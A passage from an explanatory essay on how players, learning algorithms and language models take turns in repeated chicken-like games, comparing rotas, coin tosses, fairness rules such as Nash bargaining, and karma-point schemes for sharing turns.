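The contest is still a wasteful way to choose who goes first. At δ = 0.9, the player who yields first under an agreed rota averages 4.37, more than the 4.24 each player expects from the contest. A designer whose program openly yields in the first round would therefore do better than one whose program contests it, as long as the other program reads this and dares. If both designers do this, both programs yield, earn 3 each and still have to settle the order.

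Readable memory can also shorten the contest. If one program sees the other's random draw before it moves, its best response is to make the opposite move, so turn-taking starts at once and each program averages about 4.5. Whoever wrote the program with the readable memory could make it dare in the first round every time, but this would raise its average only to 4.63, compared with 7 if the programs didn't take turns.

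Once the rota has begun, the threat of returning to the contest is enough to deter cheating. At δ = 0.9, a player who dares out of turn gets 0 now and expects 0.9 × 42.36 = 38.12 from later rounds, compared with 43.68 from yielding. Lau and Mui also consider harsher and more targeted responses, such as restarting the rota with the cheater yielding first. This also deters cheating, wastes no rounds on a new contest, and leaves p unchanged.

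In chicken, a bigger difference between the good and bad turns doesn't always make the contest last longer. Lau and Mui keep h + l fixed at 200, with s = 90, t = 10 and δ = 0.6. When the good turn is worth twice as much as the bad one, their formula gives a 35% chance of daring and an average wait of 2.2 rounds. When it is worth four times as much, players dare 48% of the time and the wait falls to 2.0 rounds, because their moves are most likely to differ when each dares half the time. At nine times as much, they dare 57% of the time and the wait starts to grow again. These differences are small, and Lau and Mui suggest using other games to test the theory.

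### Giving the good turn to whoever is behind

If the players simply alternate, the one who dares first stays slightly ahead forever. Bhaskar (2000) found in *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games* that when the players must use the same strategy, the most efficient equilibria are those that make their payoffs as equal as possible. One way to do this is to keep a running total of each player's discounted payoffs and let whoever is behind dare next.

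In Game B, suppose player 1 dares alone first and gets 7 while player 2 gets 2. Player 2 then dares in the next round. At δ = 0.9, that round's 5-point advantage is worth only 4.5, so player 2 is still behind and dares again. Player 1 dares in the fourth round. The first eight good turns go to players 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2. If the players continue forever, both average exactly 4.5, counting from the round in which their moves first differ.

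This works only if δ is at least 1/2. Below that, the loser of the first round can't catch up even by daring in every later round.

Since neither player now minds who dares first, they contest the first turn less. The table compares three rules in Game B at δ = 0.9. Under the harshest rule, the first player to dare alone keeps daring forever, as in biologists' ownership rule.

| After the moves first differ | Chance of daring until then | Average wait in rounds | Average payoff |
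|---|---|---|---|
| The first darer always dares | 0.96 | 13.5 | 2.00 |
| The players alternate | 0.48 | 2.0 | 4.24 |
| Whoever is behind dares | 0.35 | 2.2 | 4.27 |

When the winner takes everything, the players fight so hard over the first round that they earn barely more than their security level of 2. More patience would not help, because patient players hold out for longer even though they mind waiting less. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, study games in which players get nothing unless they make different moves. They prove that if the players use the same strategy, and it is of a simple kind, their payoffs can't be both nearly efficient and clearly unequal.

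Bhaskar's rule improves on alternation by only 0.03 per round. Alternation has already cut the advantage of going first from 5 per round to 0.26, so a more exact rule can remove little more conflict, and the players still have to wait until their moves differ. The wait even becomes slightly longer, but they crash in 12% of these opening rounds instead of 23%. Bhaskar noticed a similar effect in some two-round versions of chicken, where swapping roles in the second round is better for the players even though it makes their first moves more likely to match.

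The rule is also harder to follow because the order of turns depends on δ. At δ = 0.9 player 1 dares in the eleventh round, while at δ = 0.8 player 2 does. If player 1's program uses 0.9 and player 2's uses 0.8, they take turns for ten rounds, then both dare in the eleventh and crash.

Kuzmics and colleagues show that as δ approaches 1, the order settles into the Thue–Morse sequence. The sequence starts with 1 and grows by repeatedly adding a copy of itself with the players swapped: 1, then 12, then 1221, then 12212112. When players are patient enough, this order equalises their payoffs better than any pattern that repeats after a fixed number of rounds. But no machine with a fixed number of states can produce it.

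A four-round cycle gives most of the benefit. If the players repeat 1221 in Game B, their average payoffs at δ = 0.9 are 4.51 and 4.49, so the difference falls from 0.26 to 0.03.

### A rota as a small state machine

A program that follows an agreed rota needs only two states, dare and yield, and switches between them after every round. Lau and Mui's strategy needs a third state for the opening contest. The table gives all of the strategy's rules for Game B at δ = 0.9.

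| State | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | Dare with probability 0.48, otherwise yield | Yield if this program dared alone, Dare if the other did, otherwise Contest |
| Dare | Dare | Yield if this program dared alone, otherwise Contest |
| Yield | Yield | Dare if the other program dared alone, otherwise Contest |

Before relying on such a program, an opponent has to check the rule, the current state and what happens after a missed round.

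The rule is easiest to check if players must submit tables like this one. A table with three states and four possible outcomes per round has only 12 transitions to read. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the checker doesn't have to work out what an arbitrary program will do. If players can submit any program, checking whether it follows a rota is as hard as checking whether it obeys a coin, and the same remedies apply.

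Two programs that follow the same two-state rota can still be a round apart, so that they crash in one round and both yield in the next. In Game B this gives each an average of 1.5, and it continues until something resets them. The state changes during play, so an opponent can't learn it from the code alone and has to read it from the program's memory or work it out from earlier moves. Unlike private recommendations, a rota works just as well when both sides can read each other's memory, since both are meant to know who yields next.

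Two programs are most likely to get out of step when one of them misses a round. If each keeps its own count and a connection failure lets only one record the round, their records of whose turn it is will differ. Lau and Mui's strategy automatically corrects this after one round that both programs observe correctly, whatever states they were in. A crash or a mutual yield sends both to the contest, and a round in which only one dares determines who should dare next.

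The programs still lose payoff when they have to repair a disagreement about whose turn it is. At δ = 0.9 in Game B, if each program thinks it is its turn to dare, they crash and start a new contest, and each loses 6.9 on average, about one and a half rounds' worth of payoffs. If each thinks it is its turn to yield, the loss is 3.9.

Programs can avoid most of this problem by tying turns to a public round number. If they agree on the number of the current round, they don't have to agree on what happened in the last one. A player whose good turn falls in a failed round loses it, but random failures affect both players equally over time. Replaying failed rounds, though it might look fairer, would let a player who had just dared claim that the round had failed and demand to dare again.

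### A rota or a new coin each round

Each player's expected payoff in Game B is 4.5 with either a fair rota or a fair coin flipped every round. The two methods differ in how much randomness they need and in what can go wrong.

The rota needs one random bit in total, to decide who dares first. The programs then alternate, so two designers who each write a single bit into their source code don't need to add more for later rounds.

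Rigging the toss also gains a side less under a rota. With a new coin each round, a side that controls every toss gets 7 per round and the other gets 2. With a rota, a side that controls the opening toss gets 4.63 and the other gets 4.37 when δ is 0.9. The rota multiplies the gain from any bias, large or small, by (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is 1/19 here.

Taking turns also ensures that each side gets to dare equally often, five times in ten rounds. If a fair coin toss decides each round instead, there is an 11% chance that one side gets to dare at least eight times in ten. Kuzmics and colleagues make the related point that a toss equalises the players' expected payoffs but not the payoffs they end up with.

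The coin has the advantage of needing no memory, so if the programs misread one toss, the next is unaffected. No one owes anything after a toss, either. Under a rota, the player who yields first gives up 5 points relative to the other in exchange for a good turn later. That turn may never come if the other player can leave after daring, or change the game while it has the upper hand. Lau and Mui mention this worry for committees that rotate their chair, since members may fear what the first chair will do with the position. Tossing a new coin each round doesn't stop a winner from abusing its position, but the loser hasn't been counting on a promised turn.

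A shared coin also works better than turn-taking when the stakes differ between rounds. If players know the order of turns, one may try to move an important decision earlier or later so that it falls on that player's turn. Players can't do this with a coin toss they can't predict.

### The fishing sites at Alanya

Lau and Mui cite a 1992 study by Berkes, which describes how fishermen at Alanya, in Turkey, draw lots for fishing sites and take turns at them. The lottery serves the same purpose as the opening coin toss, and the rotation makes its result matter less.

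Ostrom and colleagues modelled this sort of conflict in 1994 with two fishermen and two sites. The good site is worth h and the bad one l, and if both fishermen go to the same site, they split its value equally. Going to the good site corresponds to daring. Alternation always gives the highest joint payoff, because the fishermen then use both sites every day.

Whether the fishermen need patience to keep to the rota depends on how much better the good site is. Suppose the good site is worth 10. If the bad one is worth 6, a fisherman whose turn it is to use the bad site earns 6 and would earn only 5 by sharing the good one, so he keeps to the rota for any δ, as in chicken. If the bad site is worth 4, he could gain 1 by going to the good site, so by the earlier formula δ must be above (5 − 4)/(10 − 5) = 0.2. If the bad site is worth only 1, δ must be above 0.8.

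A rota like this lets the fishermen detect cheating without an inspector. The fisherman whose turn it is has a strong reason to go to the good site, and if the other had cheated, he would find his boat there. He would also have a reason to object, because he would lose half of the site's value by sharing it.

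## Whether people, learning algorithms and language models take turns

Players who would gain from taking turns don't always work out how. Luce and Raiffa expected people to manage it, but the chicken experiments described earlier are a poor test because they reward mutual yielding at least as well as turn-taking. In Friedman and colleagues' game, for example, a pair that took turns would have averaged 400 points each per round, and a pair that always yielded, 500. A better test is a game more like Game B, where players can't do better than take turns.

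### People who can see each other's approach

In battle of the sexes, players want to match but prefer different options. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies as showing that people who play this game repeatedly alternate between the two options.

*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes a game closer to chicken, the "battle of the exes", which Hawkins and Goldstone studied in 2016. Two players each choose between a better and a worse option. If they choose differently, the one with the better option gets 3 and the other gets 2; if they choose the same option, both get nothing. Choosing the better option corresponds to daring, so this is like chicken with no reward for mutual yielding. In the equilibrium where players randomise independently, each dares 60% of the time, they make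 the same choice in 52% of rounds, and each averages 1.2 per round. If they took turns, each would average 2.5.

Hawkins and Goldstone had people play two versions of a game. In one, both players chose at the same moment. In the other, they moved towards their destinations in continuous time, so each could see where the other was heading and change course. People took turns substantially more often in the second version, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly.

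Seeing the other player's approach helps players avoid a collision, but it wouldn't obviously lead to turn-taking, because it also lets a bold player head straight for the better destination every time and leave the other to turn aside. A program that reads its opponent and yields has the same weakness. People may have taken turns anyway because fewer collisions made it easier to keep track of who had won last time.

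Reading a program can reveal what it will do in later rounds, including whether it will give up its next turn. Hawkins and Goldstone's players could only watch each other approach, which reveals a move already under way. None of the learning algorithms or language models below could read the other side's program either, so their failures to take turns don't show that readable programs would fail.

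### How equal totals can hide the absence of a rota

Researchers often judge coordination by comparing total payoffs, which don't show whether the players took turns. Suppose A and B compete for a prize eight times, and the winners are A, A, A, A, B, B, B, B. Each wins four times, as they would if they alternated, but B waits four rounds for its first win and would have nothing if the game ended after round four.

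Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore measure the order of wins. With n players, they look at every run of n consecutive rounds, so with two players they compare rounds 1 and 2, then rounds 2 and 3, and so on. Each run gets a score between 0 and 1, and the overall result is the average. In their main measure, a run scores

(f/τ)² × Σ(n − Y) / (n(n − 1))

Here f is the number of players who reached the prize at least once during the run, and τ is the number of times anyone reached it. Y is the number of players who reached it in a round, and the sum runs over all rounds. The first factor falls when the same player wins repeatedly, and the second falls when players arrive together. For two players, the second factor is the share of rounds without a tie.

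If A wins one round and B the next, f and τ are both 2 and the score is 1. If A wins both, f is 1 and the score is (1/2)² = 0.25. If they tie in both rounds, the score is 0. For eight rounds without ties, this gives the following results.

| Winners in order | Wins for A and B | Alternation score |
|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B | 4 and 4 | 1.00 |
| A B B A B A A B | 4 and 4 | 0.79 |
| A A A A B B B B | 4 and 4 | 0.36 |
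| A A A A A A A A | 8 and 0 | 0.25 |

The first three rows have identical totals but very different scores. Chance produces some alternation, so the baseline is 0.625, the average score if a fair coin picked each winner.

The measure rewards regularity, which isn't always the same as fairness. The second row is the start of the Thue–Morse sequence, which scores only 0.79 even though it can equalise payoffs better than simple alternation. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that an irregular order such as A, B, B, A can still give everyone the same number of wins in every block of n rounds.

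### Learning algorithms that compete for one prize

Papadopoulos and colleagues applied this measure to Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table of how much it expects each move to earn in each situation and updates the table after every result. The agent tries many random moves at first, then increasingly picks the move with the highest estimate.

Between two and ten of these agents raced for a jar of honey. At each step, each agent moved forward or stayed still, and the round ended when at least one reached the jar. An agent that arrived alone got 100. If several but not all arrived together, each of those got a small fixed share. Agents that didn't arrive got nothing, and neither did anyone if all arrived together. Training lasted from 1,000 rounds for two agents to about 385,000 for ten.

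The next table compares the learners with agents that moved at random. The last column shows how many agents would have to take turns perfectly, while the rest never won, to produce the same score as the learners.

| Agents | Alternation score, Q-learning | Alternation score, random moves | Equivalent number in a perfect rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 1.13 |
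| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.19 |

At every group size, the learners alternated less than they would have by chance. Yet with five agents, the lowest total payoff was 96% of the highest, which looks almost perfectly fair. Ties help explain this, since agents that keep arriving together collect the same small share without taking turns. In one version with three agents, payoff fairness fell to 0.64, while the alternation score hardly changed.

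The usual fairness ratio, the lowest total divided by the highest, has another flaw. Papadopoulos and colleagues compute it only over agents that earned something, because otherwise a single agent that earned nothing would reduce it to zero. If one of two agents wins every round, the winner's total is then both the lowest and the highest, so the ratio equals 1.

In their follow-up, *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues avoid this by dividing the average payoff by the highest, which gives 0.5 in that case. They also introduce a faster measure to compute, based on how evenly each agent's wins are spaced and whether each has won its share of rounds. When two players alternate every round, exactly one round separates a player's wins, whereas none does in A, A, A, A, B, B, B, B. The new measure ranks outcomes much as the older ones do. Learners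 in groups of three or more again scored below random play, while payoff fairness was above 0.92.

The follow-up reports that in pairs, the most relevant case for chicken, one agent came to monopolise the prize. Ordinary fairness measures do detect this. The result resembles exploitation in chicken, but in this game an agent that stays back gets nothing, the same as in a two-way tie, so it loses nothing by contesting every round. In chicken, an exploited player has a reason to keep yielding, because a crash is worse, so a monopoly could be even harder to break.

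Some of the failure may also come from what the agents could observe. In one version they saw only everyone's position, and in the other they also remembered who had won the previous round. It seems doubtful that a rota was possible in the first version, though Papadopoulos and colleagues say it was possible in both. Every round starts from the same positions, so agents following fixed, non-random rules based on position alone would produce the same result each time. The table uses the version with memory, where a simple rule such as "stay back if you won last time" would let two agents alternate. Memory helped in the largest groups. With ten agents, a related measure that rewards solo wins was 92% below random play when the agents had no memory and 10% below it when they did.

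Alternation rose early in training, while the agents were still trying random moves, then fell below the level of random play as they settled on fixed behaviour. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest several reasons. An agent that yields gives up a chance to win now, and any reward for yielding comes only some rounds later. Each agent is also learning while the others keep changing their behaviour, and the agents have no way to signal whose turn it is.

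These results apply to simple learners that train independently, and other learners have done better. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Gasparrini and Sanchez-Fibla made Q-learning agents averse to losses. The agents then took turns in the version of the battle of the exes where players can see each other approach. The player who yields in that game gets 2, so it is closer to chicken than the race for honey is.

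### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

Akata and colleagues had three of OpenAI's language models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) play a wide range of two-player games for ten rounds each. Each prompt contained the rules and the results so far, and the model responded with its next move. The models did well in games that reward self-interest and worse in those that require coordination.

GPT-4 then played battle of the sexes against a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option instead of alternating. In later studies, when both players choose the same option, the one who prefers it gets 10 and the other gets 7. Both get 0 when their choices differ. With those payoffs, a player that always chose its preferred option would earn 50 over ten rounds against this program, and the program would earn 35. If both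 alternated and chose the same option each round, each would earn 85.

GPT-4's stubbornness persisted when Akata and colleagues reworded the prompt or changed the payoffs. They say it wasn't due to an inability to predict the partner's moves. GPT-4 coordinated better when asked to predict the partner's next move before choosing its own, which suggests that it could recognise the pattern but didn't use it unless prompted.

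This result is from 2023, and GPT-4 had little room to think because it had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word). Models that reason at length before answering may predict the other player's move without being asked to.

A language model's predictions about a human partner could still be poor. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared models before and after the training that makes them helpful assistants, using data from 195 people who had played ten rounds each of the prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes against strategies derived from GPT-4. In 81 of 94 comparisons, the model predicted people's choices better before this training. The assistant versions did better in the first round of repeated games, before there was any history to learn from.

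### Later models in battle of the sexes

Newer studies have had more models play battle of the sexes, but they mostly report how often the two players match. The match rate doesn't show whether the players take turns or one side always gives in. With payoffs of 10 and 7, a pair that matches in all ten rounds earns 170 in total either way, but the players get 85 each if they take turns and 100 and 70 if the same side always gives in.

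In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the game. GPT-4o pairs coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B pairs remained largely uncoordinated.

Letting the models talk didn't reliably help. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), agents exchanged a message before each of ten rounds. Without messages, GPT-4o went from almost never matching to matching moderately often. With messages, it improved only slightly and matched less often overall. Llama 4 Maverick improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. Each set-up had only ten runs, and the results varied a lot between languages.

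The broadest study is Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, but each rate combines six different games. In battle of the sexes, one of the fixed opponents alternated between the two options, much like the program that GPT-4 failed to follow. The frontier models played each fixed opponent only once, and the pooled rates don't show whether they took turns with the alternating one. Someone could check this in the public data.

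None of these studies reports how often current frontier models take turns. The GPT-4 finding is therefore still the clearest result on alternation in battle of the sexes, but it is weak evidence about today's models.

### Later models in chicken

Affonso's results give indirect evidence about turn-taking in chicken. Of the 25 models, 20 dared (chose the risky move) in fewer than 9% of rounds. A player who takes turns dares half the time, so these models can't have been taking turns much. If two players each dare in fewer than 9% of rounds, both yield in more than 82%. That would be a good outcome in Game A but would earn them only about 3 each in Game B.

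The way some models play the prisoner's dilemma might lead them to take turns in chicken, but only if one dares and the other yields at the start. Across prisoner's dilemma games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. If two players in chicken each copied the other's last move in this way, they would swap roles after any round in which only one dared. This is the alternation rule in Lau and Mui's strategy. However, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round, and two copies that both started by yielding would usually keep yielding and never begin to take turns.

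Other models changed their behaviour at the end of the game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games in each of the first nine rounds, but in none in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. In chicken, however, turn-taking can survive a known last round.

Instructions can also make models dare. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of Mistral Large agents with selfish personalities always defected in the last round of a repeated game labelled SD, whatever kind of message they could exchange. SD apparently stands for snowdrift, another name for chicken, and if it does, every pair crashed in that round.

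### Models that switch every round without taking turns

The most direct evidence on turn-taking comes from small models. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in ten-round games, including snowdrift. Each player got 3 if both yielded and 0 if they crashed. If only one yielded, that player got 1 and the other got 5. Turn-taking and constant mutual yielding therefore both average 3 per round. The models saw the payoffs but not the name of the game, and didn't know how many rounds there would be.

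Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, changed their move almost every round. In snowdrift, both players switched after every round in 583 of 600 Qwen pairs and 526 of 599 Granite pairs. Most of these pairs switched together, so that both dared in one round and both yielded in the next. Of the pairs that always switched, only 11.8% for Qwen and 20.3% for Granite took turns. Measuring each player's behaviour separately would therefore greatly overstate how often they did so.

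Two players who switch at the same time average 1.5 in this game, half of what they would earn by taking turns. Two programs that follow the same schedule one round apart fail in the same way, and Lau and Mui's strategy would correct this failure.

The models' switching probably wasn't deliberate turn-taking, and it looks more like a habit than a response to the payoffs. They also switched in a game called harmony, where one move is better whatever the other player does and the players do best if both choose it every time. In that game, both players switched after every round in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs.

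Lorè and colleagues then let the players exchange one-sentence messages before each round. Across all four models and four games, the rate of switching fell from 64% to 19%. In snowdrift alone, it fell by 52 percentage points. Average payoffs rose in every game, and the pairs reached mutual cooperation more often, which in snowdrift means that both yield. The messages made the models' choices steadier but did not lead them to take turns. With these payoffs, the models lost nothing by not taking turns, but they would in Game B.

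## Equal chances, equal turns and equal payoffs

A fair coin gives two players the same chance of being the one to dare, and a rota gives them the same number of turns. In Game B, both schemes also give the players roughly equal average payoffs, so it hardly matters which equality counts as fairness. The choice does matter if the players meet only once or if one has more at stake.

### One encounter and many

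In a single round of Game B, a fair coin gives the players equal chances, but one gets 7 and the other gets 2. Equal turns are impossible because there is only one turn. The players get equal payoffs only if they both yield, for 3 each, or crash, for 0 each.

The philosopher John Broome defended lotteries for this kind of case in his 1990 essay *Fairness*. He argued that fairness requires satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to the strength of those claims. If two people have equal claims to something they can't share, whoever goes without is treated unfairly. A lottery partly makes up for this by giving each of them a chance as a substitute for the good.

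Broome thinks fairness concerns only how people do relative to each other. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that fairness is perfect when all candidates get the same amount, even if they get nothing. By this standard a crash is perfectly fair, so the objection to it must be that both players lose so much. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, criticises Broome for holding that fairness doesn't itself require the satisfaction of claims. If fairness does require this, a crash can be unfair to both players, since one of them could have had the road.

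Broome weighs the fairness of an equal chance against the fairness of the outcome, so a lottery can sometimes make up for a less equal result. In *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, Lazenby (2014) argues instead that fairness in outcome always comes first, and that a lottery matters only for choosing between equally fair outcomes. In a single round of Game B, mutual yielding would then be fairer than any coin toss, although each player would get 1.5 less on average. If the players reject mutual yielding for that reason, the two remaining crash-free outcomes are unequal to the same degree, and a coin is the fair way to choose between them.

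Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that an artificial lottery can be preferable to a "natural" one that people suspect of bias. In chicken, this is a reason to use a coin rather than a rule such as "whoever arrives first dares", which a fast driver could exploit.

Over a long series, a rota can equalise the players' turns, while tossing a coin each round leaves a gap. After 100 tosses, each player expects a total of 450 points, and the typical gap between their totals (one standard deviation) is 50. After 10,000 tosses, the typical gap grows to 500 points, but that is only 0.05 per round, so average payoffs come close to equal in the long run. Lazenby considers a rota fairer because it makes the outcome more equal.

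Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that under perfect alternation, no player would prefer another's record of wins to its own. This assumes that every player values a win equally.

### When one player has more at stake

Suppose player 2's payoffs in Game B are all twice as large. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | 0, 0 | 7, 4 |
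| Player 1 yields | 2, 14 | 3, 6 |

A fair coin now gives player 1 an average of 4.5 and player 2 an average of 9. A rota with equal turns does the same over many rounds. Let q be the probability that the coin tells player 1 to dare. The players then average:

- Player 1: 7q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 5q
- Player 2: 4q + 14(1 − q) = 14 − 10q

The players' expected payoffs are both 6 when q = 0.8. In a single round, the payoffs after the toss are still unequal, at either 7 and 4 or 2 and 14. In a long series, a fixed schedule in which player 1 dares in four rounds out of five gives both players an average of 6 per round without randomness.

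The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, gives a different answer. It maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. If the players fall back on their security levels, which are 2 and 4 here, the gains are 5q and 10(1 − q). Their product is 50q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1/2. In the original Game B the product is 25q(1 − q), which is also highest at q = 1/2. Doubling one player's payoffs doubles the product for every coin, so it doesn't change which coin is best.

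*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists three other common rules. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, and the utilitarian rule maximises the total payoff. The table applies all three rules to this game.

| Rule | Chance that player 1 dares | Average payoffs |
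|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.5 | 4.5 and 9 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 4.5 and 9 |
| Egalitarian (equal gains) | 0.67 | 5.33 and 7.33 |
| Equal payoffs | 0.8 | 6 and 6 |
| Utilitarian | 0 | 2 and 14 |

The utilitarian answer is the same as exploitation. Each time player 1 gives up a turn, it loses 5 points and player 2 gains 10, so the total is highest when player 1 always yields.

### What each answer assumes about payoffs

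The rules give different results because they rest on different assumptions about whether the two players' points can be compared. In game theory, a player's payoffs describe its preferences, including which gambles it would take. Doubling them all leaves those preferences unchanged, so we can't infer from the payoffs alone that player 2 cares more about the outcome.

Suppose player 2 has the same stakes as player 1 but counts them in half-dollars. A coin with q = 0.8 would then give both players an average of 6 in their own units, which is $6 for player 1 and $3 for player 2. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions avoid this mistake because their results don't depend on the units. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules require a point to be worth the same to both players. Equalizing payoffs also requires the two scales to have the same zero, so that players with 6 points each are equally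 well off.

Any rule that depends on the units of the payoffs also gives players a reason to misstate them. Under the utilitarian rule, a player in the original Game B who claimed slightly higher stakes than the other would get to dare every time. Under the equal-payoffs rule, a player would gain by understating its stakes, and one that reported half its true payoffs would get to dare 80% of the time. Players may not be able to detect this by reading each other's code, because a payoff table in a program shows only the scale its author chose.

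Ignoring units means ignoring real differences in the stakes. If player 2 is an ambulance, a fair coin seems wrong. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, allow for this by attaching weights to the players' gains in Nash's product. In this game, an ambulance whose gain had four times the weight of the other player's would dare 80% of the time. The weights express a judgement about who has the stronger claim, which is close to Broome's idea of proportional satisfaction. *Fairness as comparative desert* finds several problems in Broome's theory but defends that part of it. Someone still has to set the weights, and each player would like a higher one.

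### Crashes between two fair programs

Stastny and colleagues call a rule impartial if it treats the players alike. They show that every impartial rule recommends the fair coin in symmetric games like the original Game B, which implies that the players in that game have no reasonable ground for dispute. When the stakes are unequal, however, two designers can each adopt a defensible rule and still write incompatible programs.

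Suppose both programs read the same random number between 0 and 1, which neither side can bias. Player 1's designer believes in equal payoffs, so the program dares on draws below 0.8. Player 2's designer prefers the Nash solution, so that program dares on draws of 0.5 or more.

| Draw | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Player 1 dares, player 2 yields | 7 and 4 |
| From 0.5 to 0.8 | Both dare | 0 and 0 |
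| 0.8 or more | Player 1 yields, player 2 dares | 2 and 14 |

The players crash 30% of the time. Player 1 averages 3.9 and player 2 averages 4.8, so both do worse than they would under either rule. If each had adopted the rule that favoured the other, both would have yielded on the disputed draws, and they would have averaged 4.8 and 6.6.

A second fair coin could settle the disputed draws. Player 1 would then dare 65% of the time, and the players would average 5.25 and 7.5. But each player can shift the result in its favour by exaggerating how many draws it claims. If both claim every draw, the second coin decides every draw and their chances are equal again.

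Knowing each other's payoffs doesn't prevent this kind of failure. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of one side that considers the Nash solution fair and another that prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky. The two rules agree in the game above but can differ in others.

Stastny and colleagues tested such disagreements with learning agents that knew each other's payoffs. One of their games was a repeated battle of the sexes in which the players get 4 and 1 if they match on one option, 2 each if they match on the other, and nothing otherwise. The first option gives the higher total and the second gives equal payoffs, while choosing between them with a fair coin maximises Nash's product. The researchers trained some agents to maximise the total and others to avoid inequality as well. Agents that had trained separately with the same aim did slightly worse together than agents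 that had trained together, and agents with different aims did much worse.

The researchers then gave agents a list of acceptable rules. If an agent detected that its partner was following a different rule, it picked again from its own list instead of punishing the partner. Coordination failed only when the two lists had no rule in common. However, a flexible agent follows the rule of a partner that accepts only one, which can lower the flexible agent's payoff. In the doubled game, if player 2's program accepted either coin and player 1's accepted only q = 0.8, player 2 would average 6 instead of 9.

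### Karma accounts

So far the stakes have stayed the same from round to round. If they change, both players can gain by giving up turns that matter little to them in return for turns that matter more. A fair coin and a fixed rota both assign turns without regard to these changes.

The simplest alternative is to ask each player how urgent its need is and let the more urgent one dare. In a single encounter, both would claim the greatest possible urgency. Elokda and colleagues cite a theorem by Hylland on this problem. When there are at least three possible allocations, any rule that always makes honesty the best policy and never chooses a wasteful allocation must pick people at random and give them what they want. In chicken, a coin toss already does this.

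Honesty is easier to reward when the game is repeated. Elokda and colleagues describe commuters who each get one token for a fast lane, which they can use on one of two days. The lane has room for half of them, and each commuter has an even chance of being in a hurry each day. If a hurried trip matters more than three times as much as an ordinary one, a commuter's best choice, whatever the others do, is to offer the token on the first day only when in a hurry. A commuter who exaggerates on the first day may have no token left for the second.

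Karma accounts extend this to an indefinite series. Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, designed such a scheme for self-driving cars that meet at intersections:

1. Every car has a balance of karma points.
2. When two cars meet, each bids any number of points up to its balance.
3. The higher bidder goes first. A coin settles ties.
4. The winner pays its bid to the car that yields.

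For example, suppose both cars have 6 points, and the car in a hurry bids 4 while the other bids 1. The first car goes ahead and has 2 points left, and the other has 10. The next time they meet, the second car can outbid the first. In chicken, the higher bidder dares and the other yields, for the same reason it would yield after losing a coin toss.

Censi and colleagues simulated 200 cars over 1,000 periods. Each car was urgent half the time. A delay lowered an urgent car's payoff by 3 and didn't affect the payoff of a car that wasn't urgent. When two cars met, one always gave way, so there were no crashes. With these numbers, a coin toss lowers the two cars' combined payoff by an average of 1.5 per meeting. A controller that knew which cars were urgent could reduce this loss to 0.75, because a delay would lower payoffs only when both cars were urgent.

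Censi and colleagues computed a Nash equilibrium of the cars' bids for different values of the discount factor δ. At δ = 0.85, karma nearly matched the all-knowing controller in both average cost and the spread of costs between cars. Cars that ignored the future bid all their karma whenever they were urgent and did much worse, though still better than with a coin. If every car always bid 1, the average cost was as high as with a coin, but the costs were more equal because the karma balances kept track of who had yielded. The researchers don't fully trust their results for δ of 0.9 or more, where their algorithm may not have found an equilibrium.

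In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) compared karma with a coin, turn-taking, and a controller that sees everyone's urgency. They measured average payoffs, how equally the agents shared the turns, and how equal their payoffs were. A delay usually cost an agent 1 but occasionally cost 10. Turn-taking shared the turns most equally, and the coin did poorly on all three measures. With patient agents, karma came close to the controller's average payoff and shared both turns and payoffs much more equally than the controller did.

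In a mixed group of patient and impatient agents, the patient ones built up more karma and went first somewhat more often. A small tax on large balances, shared out equally, removed this advantage. Agents that didn't discount the future at all bid only 1 point when their need was urgent and nothing otherwise, so the bids no longer helped them take turns.

### Can a player gain by overstating its urgency?

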